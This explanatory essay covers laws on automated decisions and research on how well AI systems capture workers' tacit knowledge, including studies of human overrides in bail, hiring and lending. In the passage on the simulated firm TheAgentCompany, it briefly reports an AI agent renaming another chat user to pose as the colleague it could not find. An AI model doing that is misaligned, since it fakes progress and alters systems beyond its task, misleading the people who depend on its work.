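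Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A government can therefore pass a law that lets its benefits offices automate decisions. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

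The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. These duties do not require a person to make every decision. They were due to apply to benefits systems from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December date covers benefits systems, so the oversight rules that Monge cites do not yet bind the offices he describes.

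Britain has loosened its version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows solely automated decisions in most cases if the organisation tells people about them and lets them object and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which would include decisions on many disability claims. New Zealand has also legislated for automated welfare decisions.

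In California, by contrast, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on September 30, 2026. From July 2027, it will forbid employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. According to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026), an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, but the act does not define "primarily". Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring and promotion (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). Another new California law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment (PYMNTS, *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, 2026).

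Legislators are already changing how much authority machines have, with some increasing it and others reducing it. Their choices also affect pay. In Garicano's 2025 model, when computing power is cheap enough for AI to attempt every available problem, the effect on workers depends on whether AI may act alone. If it may, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. If every problem still needs some human act, everyone works and all the income goes to labour, but wages move closer together because deep knowledge adds less when AI supplies so much of it. A law that requires a human decision-maker might therefore keep an expert employed while making her expertise less valuable.

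### People who only sign

Requiring a human decision-maker achieves little if she approves whatever the system recommends, like a caseworker who has two hundred flagged claims to clear in a day. In an eight-hour day she has less than two and a half minutes for each claim, so she has no real chance to prevent a mistake, but her superiors can still blame her for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. This may be worse than openly automating the decision, because claimants believe that someone has considered their cases.

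One response, which Cheek argues for in his book *No One Works Here*, is to deliberately take people out of decisions that machines can make better and faster. If a caseworker's signature never changes the outcome, it only adds delay. The ministry could instead spend her salary on a proper appeals office.

Courts and legislators have tried to keep human approval from being a formality. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it, so the lender's final approval does not necessarily avoid the rule. Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is whether human involvement was "meaningful".

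California's corroboration requirement demands more than a signature, but it can still let a mistake through. In an example from the National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), a system analyzes timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer checks her personnel file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer may not use the flag to dismiss her. However, the act lets reviewers corroborate a decision with either the data behind the system's output or other evidence. A reviewer who checked only the timecards would find the same absences and might confirm the mistake.

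A person can also exercise judgment without considering every case. An engineer who certifies a lift does not watch each journey, but she has a reason to reject a dangerous design because she risks her licence by approving it. An official responsible for a benefits system could likewise examine its errors and refuse to approve it. To do this, she would need time to investigate, access to the records, and protection from being fired for refusing.

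### Moving the boundaries of a job

Garicano's argument depends on tasks staying together, but firms can redraw the boundaries of a job. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models how they choose those boundaries. A job's wage depends on its most expert task, so an employer overpays for simple work when an expert does it. If someone else does the simple work, whoever takes over the case must spend time working out what has already happened. The employer weighs the extra wages against the lost time.

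Suppose a claim needs an hour of expert work from a senior officer, who costs £60 an hour, and an hour of simple work that a junior could do for £25. If the senior officer does everything, the claim costs £120. Splitting the work costs £85, plus the senior officer's time to catch up on what the junior did. If catching up takes 45 minutes, the total is £130, and the ministry leaves the work with one person. If a good AI summary of the file cuts catching up to ten minutes, the total falls to £95, and the ministry splits the work even though AI has taken over neither task. Gans likewise finds that AI can rearrange jobs just by reducing the context that people lose when work changes hands.

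AI need not make jobs narrower. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents a similar model in which shorter hand-offs favour splitting a job, but shorter tasks favour combining them, and AI can shorten both. Gans also finds that automation can widen some jobs when running the machine requires context that the worker already has. A bundle of tasks that looks strong today may therefore depend more on current hand-off costs than on any permanent feature of the work.

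Protecting a top job can eliminate the less expert job below it, which is Gans's most awkward result for the argument from authority. If only the senior officer may sign a decision, the ministry can give her an AI system that does the junior's checks, after which the ministry no longer needs the junior. An office could satisfy every rule that requires a human decision-maker and still lose most of its caseworkers, including the ones who knew about the hostel.

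## How much unwritten knowledge AI systems pick up

Losing the caseworkers who knew about the hostel would matter less if the ministry's AI system had learned what they knew. The argument for caution assumes that it has not, because AI systems learn only from recorded information. But a record of people at work may contain far more of their knowledge than they could have put in a manual, and there is now some evidence about how much of that knowledge a system can learn.

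### A call centre that kept everything

The best evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software to small American firms. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by text chat. An AI firm had further trained a language model from OpenAI's GPT family on the company's past chats. Labels showed whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and the AI firm also marked chats by agents the company considered top performers. The resulting assistant read chats live and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

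The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021. Only two people ran the training sessions, and managers avoided sending a whole team at once, so colleagues in the same job started using it in different months. The researchers could therefore compare the change in an agent's work after she got the assistant with the change over the same period among agents without it. Before any adjustment, the figures showed agents resolving about 2.0 problems an hour without the assistant and 2.5 after they got it. After allowing for the time of year, ordinary practice and differences between agents, the researchers attributed an increase of 0.3 problems an hour, or 15%, to the assistant.

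New and less skilled agents gained the most. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more and did slightly worse on quality. Agents in their first month resolved about 0.7 more problems an hour, and those with more than a year's experience did not improve. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

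This is what one would expect if the assistant were passing on the habits of the best agents, since experts already have those habits and novices don't. Top agents tended, for example, to ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis. Managers seldom taught this, and often told agents only to finish chats faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the text of chats on a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Among agents with the assistant, the similarity between strong and weak agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61. That is a fairly large change, since one agent's own chats from different months scored only 0.67. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because customers may also have started asking about different things.

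The assistant sometimes failed for minutes or hours, which let the researchers test whether agents were learning from its suggestions or only copying them. Agents who lost it a month after they started using it handled chats little faster than they had before its introduction. After three months, they were noticeably faster even without it. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. These estimates are noisy, and outages were rare and not random. The estimates also cover only the length of chats, because the researchers' data did not show which individual chats had solved the customer's problem. Still, they suggest that less skilled agents learned some of what the model had picked up from skilled ones.

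It is harder to say how much of this knowledge was tacit, because the assistant also linked to technical documents and improved the agents' English. It saved agents the most time on problems they had seldom met (15%, compared with 10% for those they met most often). The larger saving could have come from the assistant passing on the unspoken skill of colleagues who had met the problem before, or just from a link to the right page. The study does not separate these explanations.

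A call centre is also unusually easy to learn from. The whole exchange between agent and customer is text, so the record contains nearly everything the customer could see. The company measured speed, solved problems and customer satisfaction, so the AI firm knew what to imitate. There were millions of chats about a fairly stable product. A benefits office, by contrast, has files that leave out the interview, and it may never discover that it turned away an honest claimant. The call centre agents also remained in charge of each chat and followed only 38% of suggestions on average. The 15% gain is therefore evidence that the model can assist agents, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the model had answered customers alone.

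*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with a worse result for top agents, in a more recent experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. Customer-service agents with low ratings gained most from an AI assistant, but agents in the top fifth got lower ratings than before and more repeat contacts from customers. Alibaba's best agents used the assistant less than others and trusted it less, which does not fit with relying too much on suggestions, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues had wondered whether their own top agents were doing. The assistant may just have interrupted Alibaba's best agents. Both experiments show AI bringing weak agents closer to good ones, but give no sign that it had captured everything the best agents knew.

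### What physicists tell each other

Harry Collins, who introduced the idea of collective tacit knowledge, thinks the difficulty begins where people are still working something out in conversation. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives an example from the physics of gravitational waves. Physicists detect these tiny ripples in space by sending laser light down long tubes that contain a vacuum. Collins once sent a small group of these physicists a paper by a physics professor who disputed that such detectors could work. They ignored it, even though its equations and figures were clear and one of them remarked that the professor knew how to write a scientific paper.

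Collins compiled eight reasons from their answers and his own knowledge of the field. The physicists had never heard of the journal or the author. They had not seen similar work by him and knew of little he had achieved. The journal's authors mostly cited one another. The argument looked like a typical attack on relativity, a kind that had long since failed to persuade anyone. Something about the style also counted against the paper, and the physicists' training had taught them which journals to read and which to ignore.

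Collins and Thorne argue that physicists pick up these judgments mainly by talking to one another in small, closed groups, and that language models have no access to those conversations. But they did not show the fringe paper to any model. In April 2025 they asked models including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 whether vaccines cause autism. All the models said no, as Collins and Thorne expected for a question on which the scientific literature is settled.

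They then tried a question that nobody had written about, a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original problem, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers to let her switch. Switching raises her chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In the new version, the players are among the few survivors of an apocalypse. A goat gives milk and meat, and a car is not much use without petrol, so a sensible contestant might prefer a goat and stay with her first box.

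All 20 models in this test, which included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude, told her to switch. The ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted all raised the possibility that she would want the goat. (They set aside four other replies, two because they gave no explanation and two because the respondents were still disputing the original puzzle.)

This is a real failure, but a strange example of missing tacit knowledge. Any model trained on a large part of the internet has been trained on text about milk, meat and petrol shortages. The models did not use that information, probably because the question looked so much like a famous one. Collins and Thorne call this *overshadowing*, and give another example in which GPT-4o put the chance that a cat was alive at 50% after being told that the cat was dead when it went into the box. Recording more conversations would not obviously help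 with this problem.

Collins and Thorne also think models can seem to get cleverer because people have discussed a puzzle online or developers have corrected the model by hand. This is how they explain ChatGPT's answers to a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors, through which the contestant could see the car. ChatGPT failed it in 2023 but later got it right. They expect the same to happen with the goats. However, models would also start to pass if they had become better at reasoning, so a pass wouldn't show which explanation was right. Unpublished puzzles could distinguish the two. Collins tried something close to this when he invented a version in which the goats leave droppings on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

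But if they are right about where the physicists' judgment comes from, a model that has never heard the conversations will lack whatever can be learned only from them. A model might still be able to learn it from recordings. Several of the eight reasons do not even require recordings, because a citation database would show the author's publications and how often the journal's authors cite one another. Collins and Thorne reply that no one could say how much mutual citation is too much. That is true, but a model trained on examples does not need a stated threshold.

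Researchers could test this directly by giving a model a few hundred papers, some from the fringe, and comparing its choices with those of the physicists. They would then repeat the test after letting the model learn from recordings of the group's meetings. If its choices moved much closer to the physicists', the obstacle was a missing record. If they did not, Collins would have better evidence that a listener can't pick up some of what the physicists know.

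Collins and Thorne partly concede this. They accept that models may soon learn from speech, writing that "the potential is there". They think this would be dangerous, because physicists control who takes part in their discussions, and a model that learned from all speech would have no such filter. A laboratory could deal with that by choosing which meetings to record. Collins and Thorne also note that Collins, after 45 years among these physicists, still lacks an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, and they think a model would lack one too. It is unclear how far training on physics textbooks would make up for this.

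Their most durable point is that written explanations lag behind practice, and it comes from Collins's early work on a type of laser. Some scientists who built one from the circuit diagram put its heavy capacitor on the bench, where there was plenty of room, and the laser did not work. Those who had learned from a laboratory with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down above the top electrode, as people there did, which kept the connecting wire short. Laser builders generally understood only later that a long wire has too much inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current. By the time they could write this down, scientists elsewhere were relying on new tricks that no one had explained yet. A system that learns only from documents will therefore always be somewhat behind the people doing the work, even if each thing they know is eventually written down.

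### Matching a decision and knowing the reason

A system can also reproduce people's decisions without having learned what they know. Researchers found that an image-recognition model that was good at identifying horses relied on a watermark on the horse pictures. A benefits system might likewise agree with caseworkers on nearly every old claim by relying on which bank the claimant uses, because honest claimants in that town tend to use the same one. Its decisions would become unreliable once that bank closed.

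In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) offers a way to make this distinction precise, using the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge. A system merely *conforms* to a rule if its answers match the ones the rule would give. It knows the rule explicitly if someone has stored the rule in it and it looks the rule up. It knows the rule tacitly if nobody has written the rule into it, but something inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the answers that fit the rule.

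Davies doubted that neural networks could meet this standard. Budding argues that language models can, and that some probably do. Her main evidence is an experiment in which researchers found the part of a model that linked the Eiffel Tower to Paris and altered it to link the tower to Berlin. The model then gave Berlin as the tower's location and the Brandenburg Gate as a landmark visitors would pass on the way there. Since one alteration changed several related answers, those answers probably had a common cause inside the model. Budding describes the evidence as preliminary and acknowledges that some philosophers would not call such a state knowledge.

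If she is right, a system can acquire rules that no programmer gave it, and these can do more than match past decisions. Critics like Collins would ask for more. Anyone can state where the Eiffel Tower is, so the example does not show that a model can learn what people cannot state. Davies defines tacit knowledge by how a system holds a rule, not by whether a person can state it, as Polanyi did.

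The definition may be most useful for checking systems before an office relies on them. Engineers could alter the parts of a benefits system that respond to the claimant's bank, which no one can do with a caseworker, and see whether the system's decisions change. If they change, the system has probably learned the wrong thing, even if it scores well on old claims.

### Programmers and the context they carry

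Even in software projects, where most of the work is on a computer and AI should be well placed to find unstated knowledge, the reasons for the work often aren't recorded. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) argues that such undocumented knowledge leaves only a faint "digital shadow" in the data that AI systems learn from. Shaw describes several papers at a 2026 conference that used AI to recover the design of software from its code. The AI systems largely found the parts and how they connected, but largely failed to recover the ideas that had led programmers to arrange them that way.

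*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial of AI on work of this kind by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from software projects they already worked on, and METR randomly selected the tasks for which they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had.

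The researchers proposed unstated context as one of several causes of the delay. One programmer explained that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older versions, and that the model lacked this information. He could tell the researchers this, so the knowledge was unrecorded rather than tacit. The other proposed causes included the size of the projects, the unreliability of the models and the programmers' familiarity with the code, which left AI with little to add. The researchers did not vary how much information the models received, so the trial can't show how much of the delay came from missing context.

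METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. It began in August 2025, when programmers had started to use *agents* such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out many steps by themselves. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial (with a range from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the newcomers (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

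METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The measured average saving would be 22% if she submitted all ten, but 5% if she held back the last two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some programmers, and those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

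These figures are weak, but they are some evidence against treating unstated context as a fixed barrier. The programmers presumably hadn't written down everything they knew about their projects between the two trials, yet AI had probably stopped slowing them down. Newer tools can search a whole project for clues and infer some of the missing context. But the programmers still set the tasks, checked the results, and could supply whatever context the agent lacked. Without them, an agent would need information that the odd line must stay, or a way to find the person who has it.

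*GDPval* (OpenAI, 2025) tests AI models on tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own work. In one experiment, OpenAI cut the instructions to less than half their length, leaving out details such as where to look in the attached files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter instructions, and most requests at work are more like the short version. But the professionals had been able to write down the missing details, so this result also concerns unrecorded knowledge.

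A simulated workplace can show how AI agents perform when they aren't missing any tacit knowledge. *TheAgentCompany*, which Xu and colleagues published in December 2024, simulates a software firm with its own files, internal websites and chat system, where language models play the colleagues. An agent could find what it needed in the files or by asking someone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at first, completed only 24% of the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro later reached about 30%. One agent could not find the right colleague in the chat system, so it renamed another user to match. Both models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. But the failures show that agents can fail for reasons other than missing tacit knowledge, because a firm invented for a test has no unwritten history. That also means a perfect score there would not show that an agent could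 cope in a real firm.

### What better models and more recording would fix

Some systems fail because nobody recorded the information they needed. Shaw describes a chemical plant that had just built a central control room, where staff could watch data from the whole site. The room gave them less control than managers had expected, because experienced operators used to notice trouble from a new smell or a change in a sound as they walked around, and they couldn't do that from the control room. A better model given the same data would have missed the smell too. More sensors might catch it, but the company would first have to learn which smells mattered, and the operators might not be able to explain that.

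Often no one person knows what should go in the record. Shaw also describes software for measuring wafers in a semiconductor factory. Its programmers collected some data for their own use and changed what they collected when the process changed. Other teams then complained because they had come to depend on the data without saying so. The separate tray that protected hostel residents in the benefits office was a similar dependency. An AI system with access to everyone's files might find such dependencies sooner than any member of staff, if they leave a trace there.

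In other cases the information exists, but the system does not carry it from one task to the next. After training, a language model has only the information about current work that people or other software give it. Suppose a claimant tells the benefits system on Monday morning that the fish-processing plant has changed its pay dates. The transcript contains the fact, but unless something stores it and brings it up again, the system will be unable to make sense of the next claimant's bank statement that afternoon. A caseworker would have remembered the change and probably told colleagues about it. Better models would help, together with software that saves lessons and finds the relevant ones later, but more recording would not. Such a system could do better than the caseworker, since it could send the new pay dates to twenty offices at once, though it would also need a way to drop old lessons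 when the plant changed its dates again.

The hardest knowledge for AI systems to pick up is the kind people gain only by belonging to a group. Part of the difficulty is access. The physicists speak frankly because they know who is in the room, and Garicano's electrician admits only to a manager he trusts that he can work elsewhere. A recording device in either place might change what people say.

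Another part concerns who sets the standard. A model might learn exactly how much irregularity the office let pass last year, but then the caseworkers argue over a difficult case and become stricter. The model can learn the new standard from their later decisions, but it had no part in setting it. It could have offered an opinion, perhaps a good one, but whether that opinion counted would depend on whether the caseworkers accepted it as coming from one of them. Neither a better model nor a fuller record can determine that. Turner, who doubts that collective tacit knowledge exists, would expect less to depend on being one of the group.

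| What the system lacks | Example in the benefits office | Would better models fix it? | Would wider recording fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record | The claimant's voice on the telephone | Only where other records allow a good guess | Yes, if someone knows what to record |
| Memory across tasks | A new pay date, learned in one interview and lost by the next | Yes, with a way to store and update lessons | No, the transcript already exists |
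| Membership | A say in how much irregularity to let pass | No | No |

How an office records its knowledge also affects how much an AI system picks up. An office can ask experienced staff for their criteria and give the system a checklist, but this may leave out some of their judgment. When Spangher and colleagues trained models to predict people's preferences, the more weight a model gave to stated criteria, the more it lost of the preferences those criteria did not capture. Giving more weight to the uncaptured preferences did not cause a similar loss of the stated criteria. A ministry that wanted its system to learn caseworkers' judgment might therefore do better to keep many examples of real decisions alongside the checklist, though the system's decisions would then be harder to explain to the people affected.

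### Why staff might keep quiet

All this assumes that staff are willing to be recorded, but they have good reasons to refuse. In the call centre, the top agents supplied many of the best examples and gained almost nothing from the assistant. Bonuses made up an estimated 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, and managers told the researchers that companies commonly raise their targets when too many agents meet them. If the assistant used the top agents' examples to help enough novices reach the targets, companies could raise them and make the top agents' own bonuses harder to earn.

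Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that the best customer support agents will stop producing new solutions when the AI already suggests an adequate one, which would leave later versions of the model with less to learn from. They saw no such decline during the study. They raise the possibility of paying workers for the examples they provide, but the payment might have to be large. Suppose a ministry offers a caseworker £500 to spend a month explaining her decisions to a new system. She thinks that agreeing would add ten percentage points to her chance of losing her job, and that losing it would cost her £30,000. The ministry would have to pay her at least £3,000 to cover her expected loss.

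Officials sometimes leave things unwritten to protect other people. A caseworker who lets a small irregularity pass may leave it out of the file because an auditor who saw it would have to stop the claimant's payment. If the ministry records every interview, she can no longer keep the irregularity off the record, and she may start to enforce the rule as written. An AI system that learns from her work would then wrongly learn that the office has always been strict.

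## Whether officials and managers use unrecorded knowledge well

A caseworker who keeps an irregularity off the record may be protecting an honest claimant or favouring someone who reminds her of her sister. People who want to keep her in the job assume that she usually makes good use of what she knows. Researchers can check this where officials see a model's recommendation and are free to depart from it. Several studies have measured whether these departures, called *overrides*, make decisions better or worse.

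### When an override helps

Suppose a model recommends paying or refusing each of 100 benefit claims and is right about 80 of them. A caseworker reviews the claims and reverses 20 recommendations. If she chose those 20 at random, about 4 of the reversals would correct errors, because the model is wrong a fifth of the time. The other 16 would overturn correct recommendations, leaving the office with about 68 right decisions instead of 80.

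| How the caseworker chooses 20 claims to reverse | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations spoiled | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reverses none | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| At random | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| With some knowledge | 8 | 12 | 76 |
| With good knowledge | 12 | 8 | 84 |

The caseworker with some knowledge still makes the office's decisions worse. The model is wrong twice as often on the claims she reverses as on claims in general, so she has information that the model lacks. But she acts on it too often, and the office would do better to ignore her. Her overrides help only if more than half of the recommendations she reverses were wrong, which might be true if she reversed only the five she doubted most.

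The one-half threshold assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If wrongly refusing a claim is three times as bad as wrongly paying one, a caseworker who turns refusals into payments does more good than harm as long as more than a quarter of those refusals were wrong. An auditor who counted the caseworker's mistakes without weighing how bad each was might find that most of the overrides were wrong, and forbid them even though they were worth making overall.

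An override can reflect different priorities as well as different knowledge. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) examined a risk score that helps American judges decide whom to release before trial. The score's recommendations seemed unnecessarily severe unless one gave enough weight to preventing new crimes. A judge who released people against those recommendations might still have accepted the score's estimate of every defendant's risk.

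### The conduct nobody observes

To count good and bad overrides, a researcher has to know how each case would have turned out under the other decision. When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether he comes back for his hearing and whether the police arrest him again, but if she detains him, nobody learns what he would have done. This is called the *selective labels* problem because the outcomes, or labels, exist only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected.

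Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those 80 miss court or get arrested again. An algorithm would also have released 80, including 10 she detained. A researcher could assume that those 10 would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But the judge may have detained them because of something not in their records, so the researcher would be assuming that her private knowledge is worthless instead of testing it.

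Courts that assign judges by rota offer a way round this, because every judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 95 of every 100 defendants with low risk scores, and 19 of them commit misconduct. If the judge had released all 100, the total would have been between 19 and 24. The same range should apply to every 100 low-risk defendants who come before the other judges, including those whom stricter judges detain. With enough judges, a researcher can plot misconduct against the release rate and extend the line to a release rate of 100%.

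### Sixty-two bail judges

An influential 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors found that an algorithm could do substantially better than a bail judge working alone. They compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look inaccurate merely because she released more people. The study left open whether a judge who could see an algorithm's advice and override it would do better than the algorithm.

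Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied that question in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report that scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. The report recommended detaining anyone with the highest score for new arrests. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

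Judges' overrides of the algorithm mostly led to worse outcomes. Misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. About 90% did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. The 2025 journal version by Angelova and colleagues reports the same split.

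These results depend heavily on the rota. Without it, Angelova and colleagues could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. Even with it, their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for the court to identify the 10%, about six of the 62 judges, and let only them override the algorithm.

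The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on its risk factors. They seem to have differed in how they used the other information available to them. To check this, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from those risk factors. It captured their general habits but nothing they had taken from the rest of the report. The better judges outperformed the algorithm's predictions of their decisions, so the additional information was helping them. The others did worse than the predictions and would have improved by following their own habits more consistently.

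In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to news. After hearing a case in which a defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain other people with low scores, though misconduct did not measurably change. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. However, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, treats the evidence on why the better judges did better as only suggestive because there were so few of them.

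The judges in this study had little opportunity to use tacit knowledge. They generally made up their minds from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The facts that helped the better judges were often on paper, for example that a defendant was homeless or showed signs of mental illness. The algorithm missed them because it was a simple points score that used only certain risk factors. A current language model could read the whole report and might learn to use those facts as the better judges did. The study therefore shows that many officials misuse information, but it is less informative about what a judge might learn from an hour with the defendant.

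Some overrides may not reflect anything the judge knows. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Advice to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Her results fit the idea that a recommendation changes a decision's consequences for the judge, perhaps by giving the judge an excuse if the defendant commits a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, presumably without having learned anything new about defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

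Overrides can also consistently disadvantage one group. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, so a tool meant to reform bail increased racial disparities.

### Hiring against the test

Employers face the selective labels problem too, because a firm never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Staff hired after a site introduced the test stayed about 25% longer, which matters in jobs where the median worker leaves after 99 days and spends the first weeks in paid training.

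The researchers then looked at *exceptions*, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among 445 managers, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with colleagues at the same site choosing from similar applicants. If these managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful about an applicant, their hires should have stayed longer.

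The data behind this comparison do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined an offer would look as if she had ignored the test. The result still held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to have happened.

The researchers could also see how long some passed-over applicants lasted, because managers sometimes hired them a month or more later. Green applicants whom managers had first passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red one did. For green applicants passed over for a yellow one, the difference was only 4%, too small to distinguish from chance. The mistake seems clearest where managers departed furthest from the test.

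Hoffman and colleagues could measure output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and they found no sign that managers' exceptions improved it by much. This gives little support to the idea that managers were giving up loyalty to get faster workers.

These managers had little chance to learn from their mistakes because they did not usually supervise the people they hired. The work was also simple and done individually, so there may have been little for a perceptive interviewer to notice. Hoffman and colleagues warn against applying their result to skilled jobs and cite evidence that expert reviewers of scientific proposals detect quality that does not show up in a CV or other measurements.

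### Who should conduct the interview?

A recruiter who talks to an applicant may learn something that never reaches the file. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested how much that conversation helps, working with a recruitment company that received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The main comparison between human and AI interviews covers 53,660 applicants, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment.

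Human recruiters made every hiring decision. They had interviewed some applicants themselves and knew the others only from the AI interview and a standard test. The experiment therefore shows what happens when AI collects the information but a person still decides.

Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, an increase of 12%. More offers alone do not mean better decisions, but the share of all applicants who took a job and stayed at least a month rose by 17%. If the extra offers had gone to weaker people, this share should have risen by less than the offers did. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to still be there after a month. Jabarian and Henkel add in a 2026 revision that the people hired were no less productive.

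The recruiters had not expected this. About 60% of those surveyed thought AI interviews would be of lower quality, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an account from Jabarian's university. One explanation is that the AI was more consistent. It covered the required topics slightly more often (42% of its interviews were comprehensive by the researchers' measure, compared with 39% for human recruiters), and its conversations contained more of what recruiters had found useful in the past. A somewhat better record of the interview was worth more than whatever recruiters gained by conducting it themselves.

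This is substantial evidence against the value of soft information, but in a setting where there may not be much of it. Jabarian thinks current voice AI suits structured jobs that firms fill in large numbers. Five per cent of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the AI interviews had technical trouble. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company after the study ended, so a replication by someone else would be useful.

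*Better Together* (2025) reports related experiments in which some recruiters saw a report of an AI interview as well as the applicant's CV. Those recruiters chose people whose CVs were weaker but whose skills the AI rated higher. But only about a quarter of invited applicants completed the interview, so an employer that required one might lose good candidates before any human or AI recruiter had considered them.

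### Car loans

In the best evidence on lending, human underwriters did worse than an algorithm on unusual cases, where one might most expect human judgment to help. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) reports an experiment in which a car-loan company randomly assigned 140,000 applications to an algorithm or to human underwriters, who decide whether to lend and on what terms. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The published version finds that the underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters did much worse, while the algorithm's results changed little.

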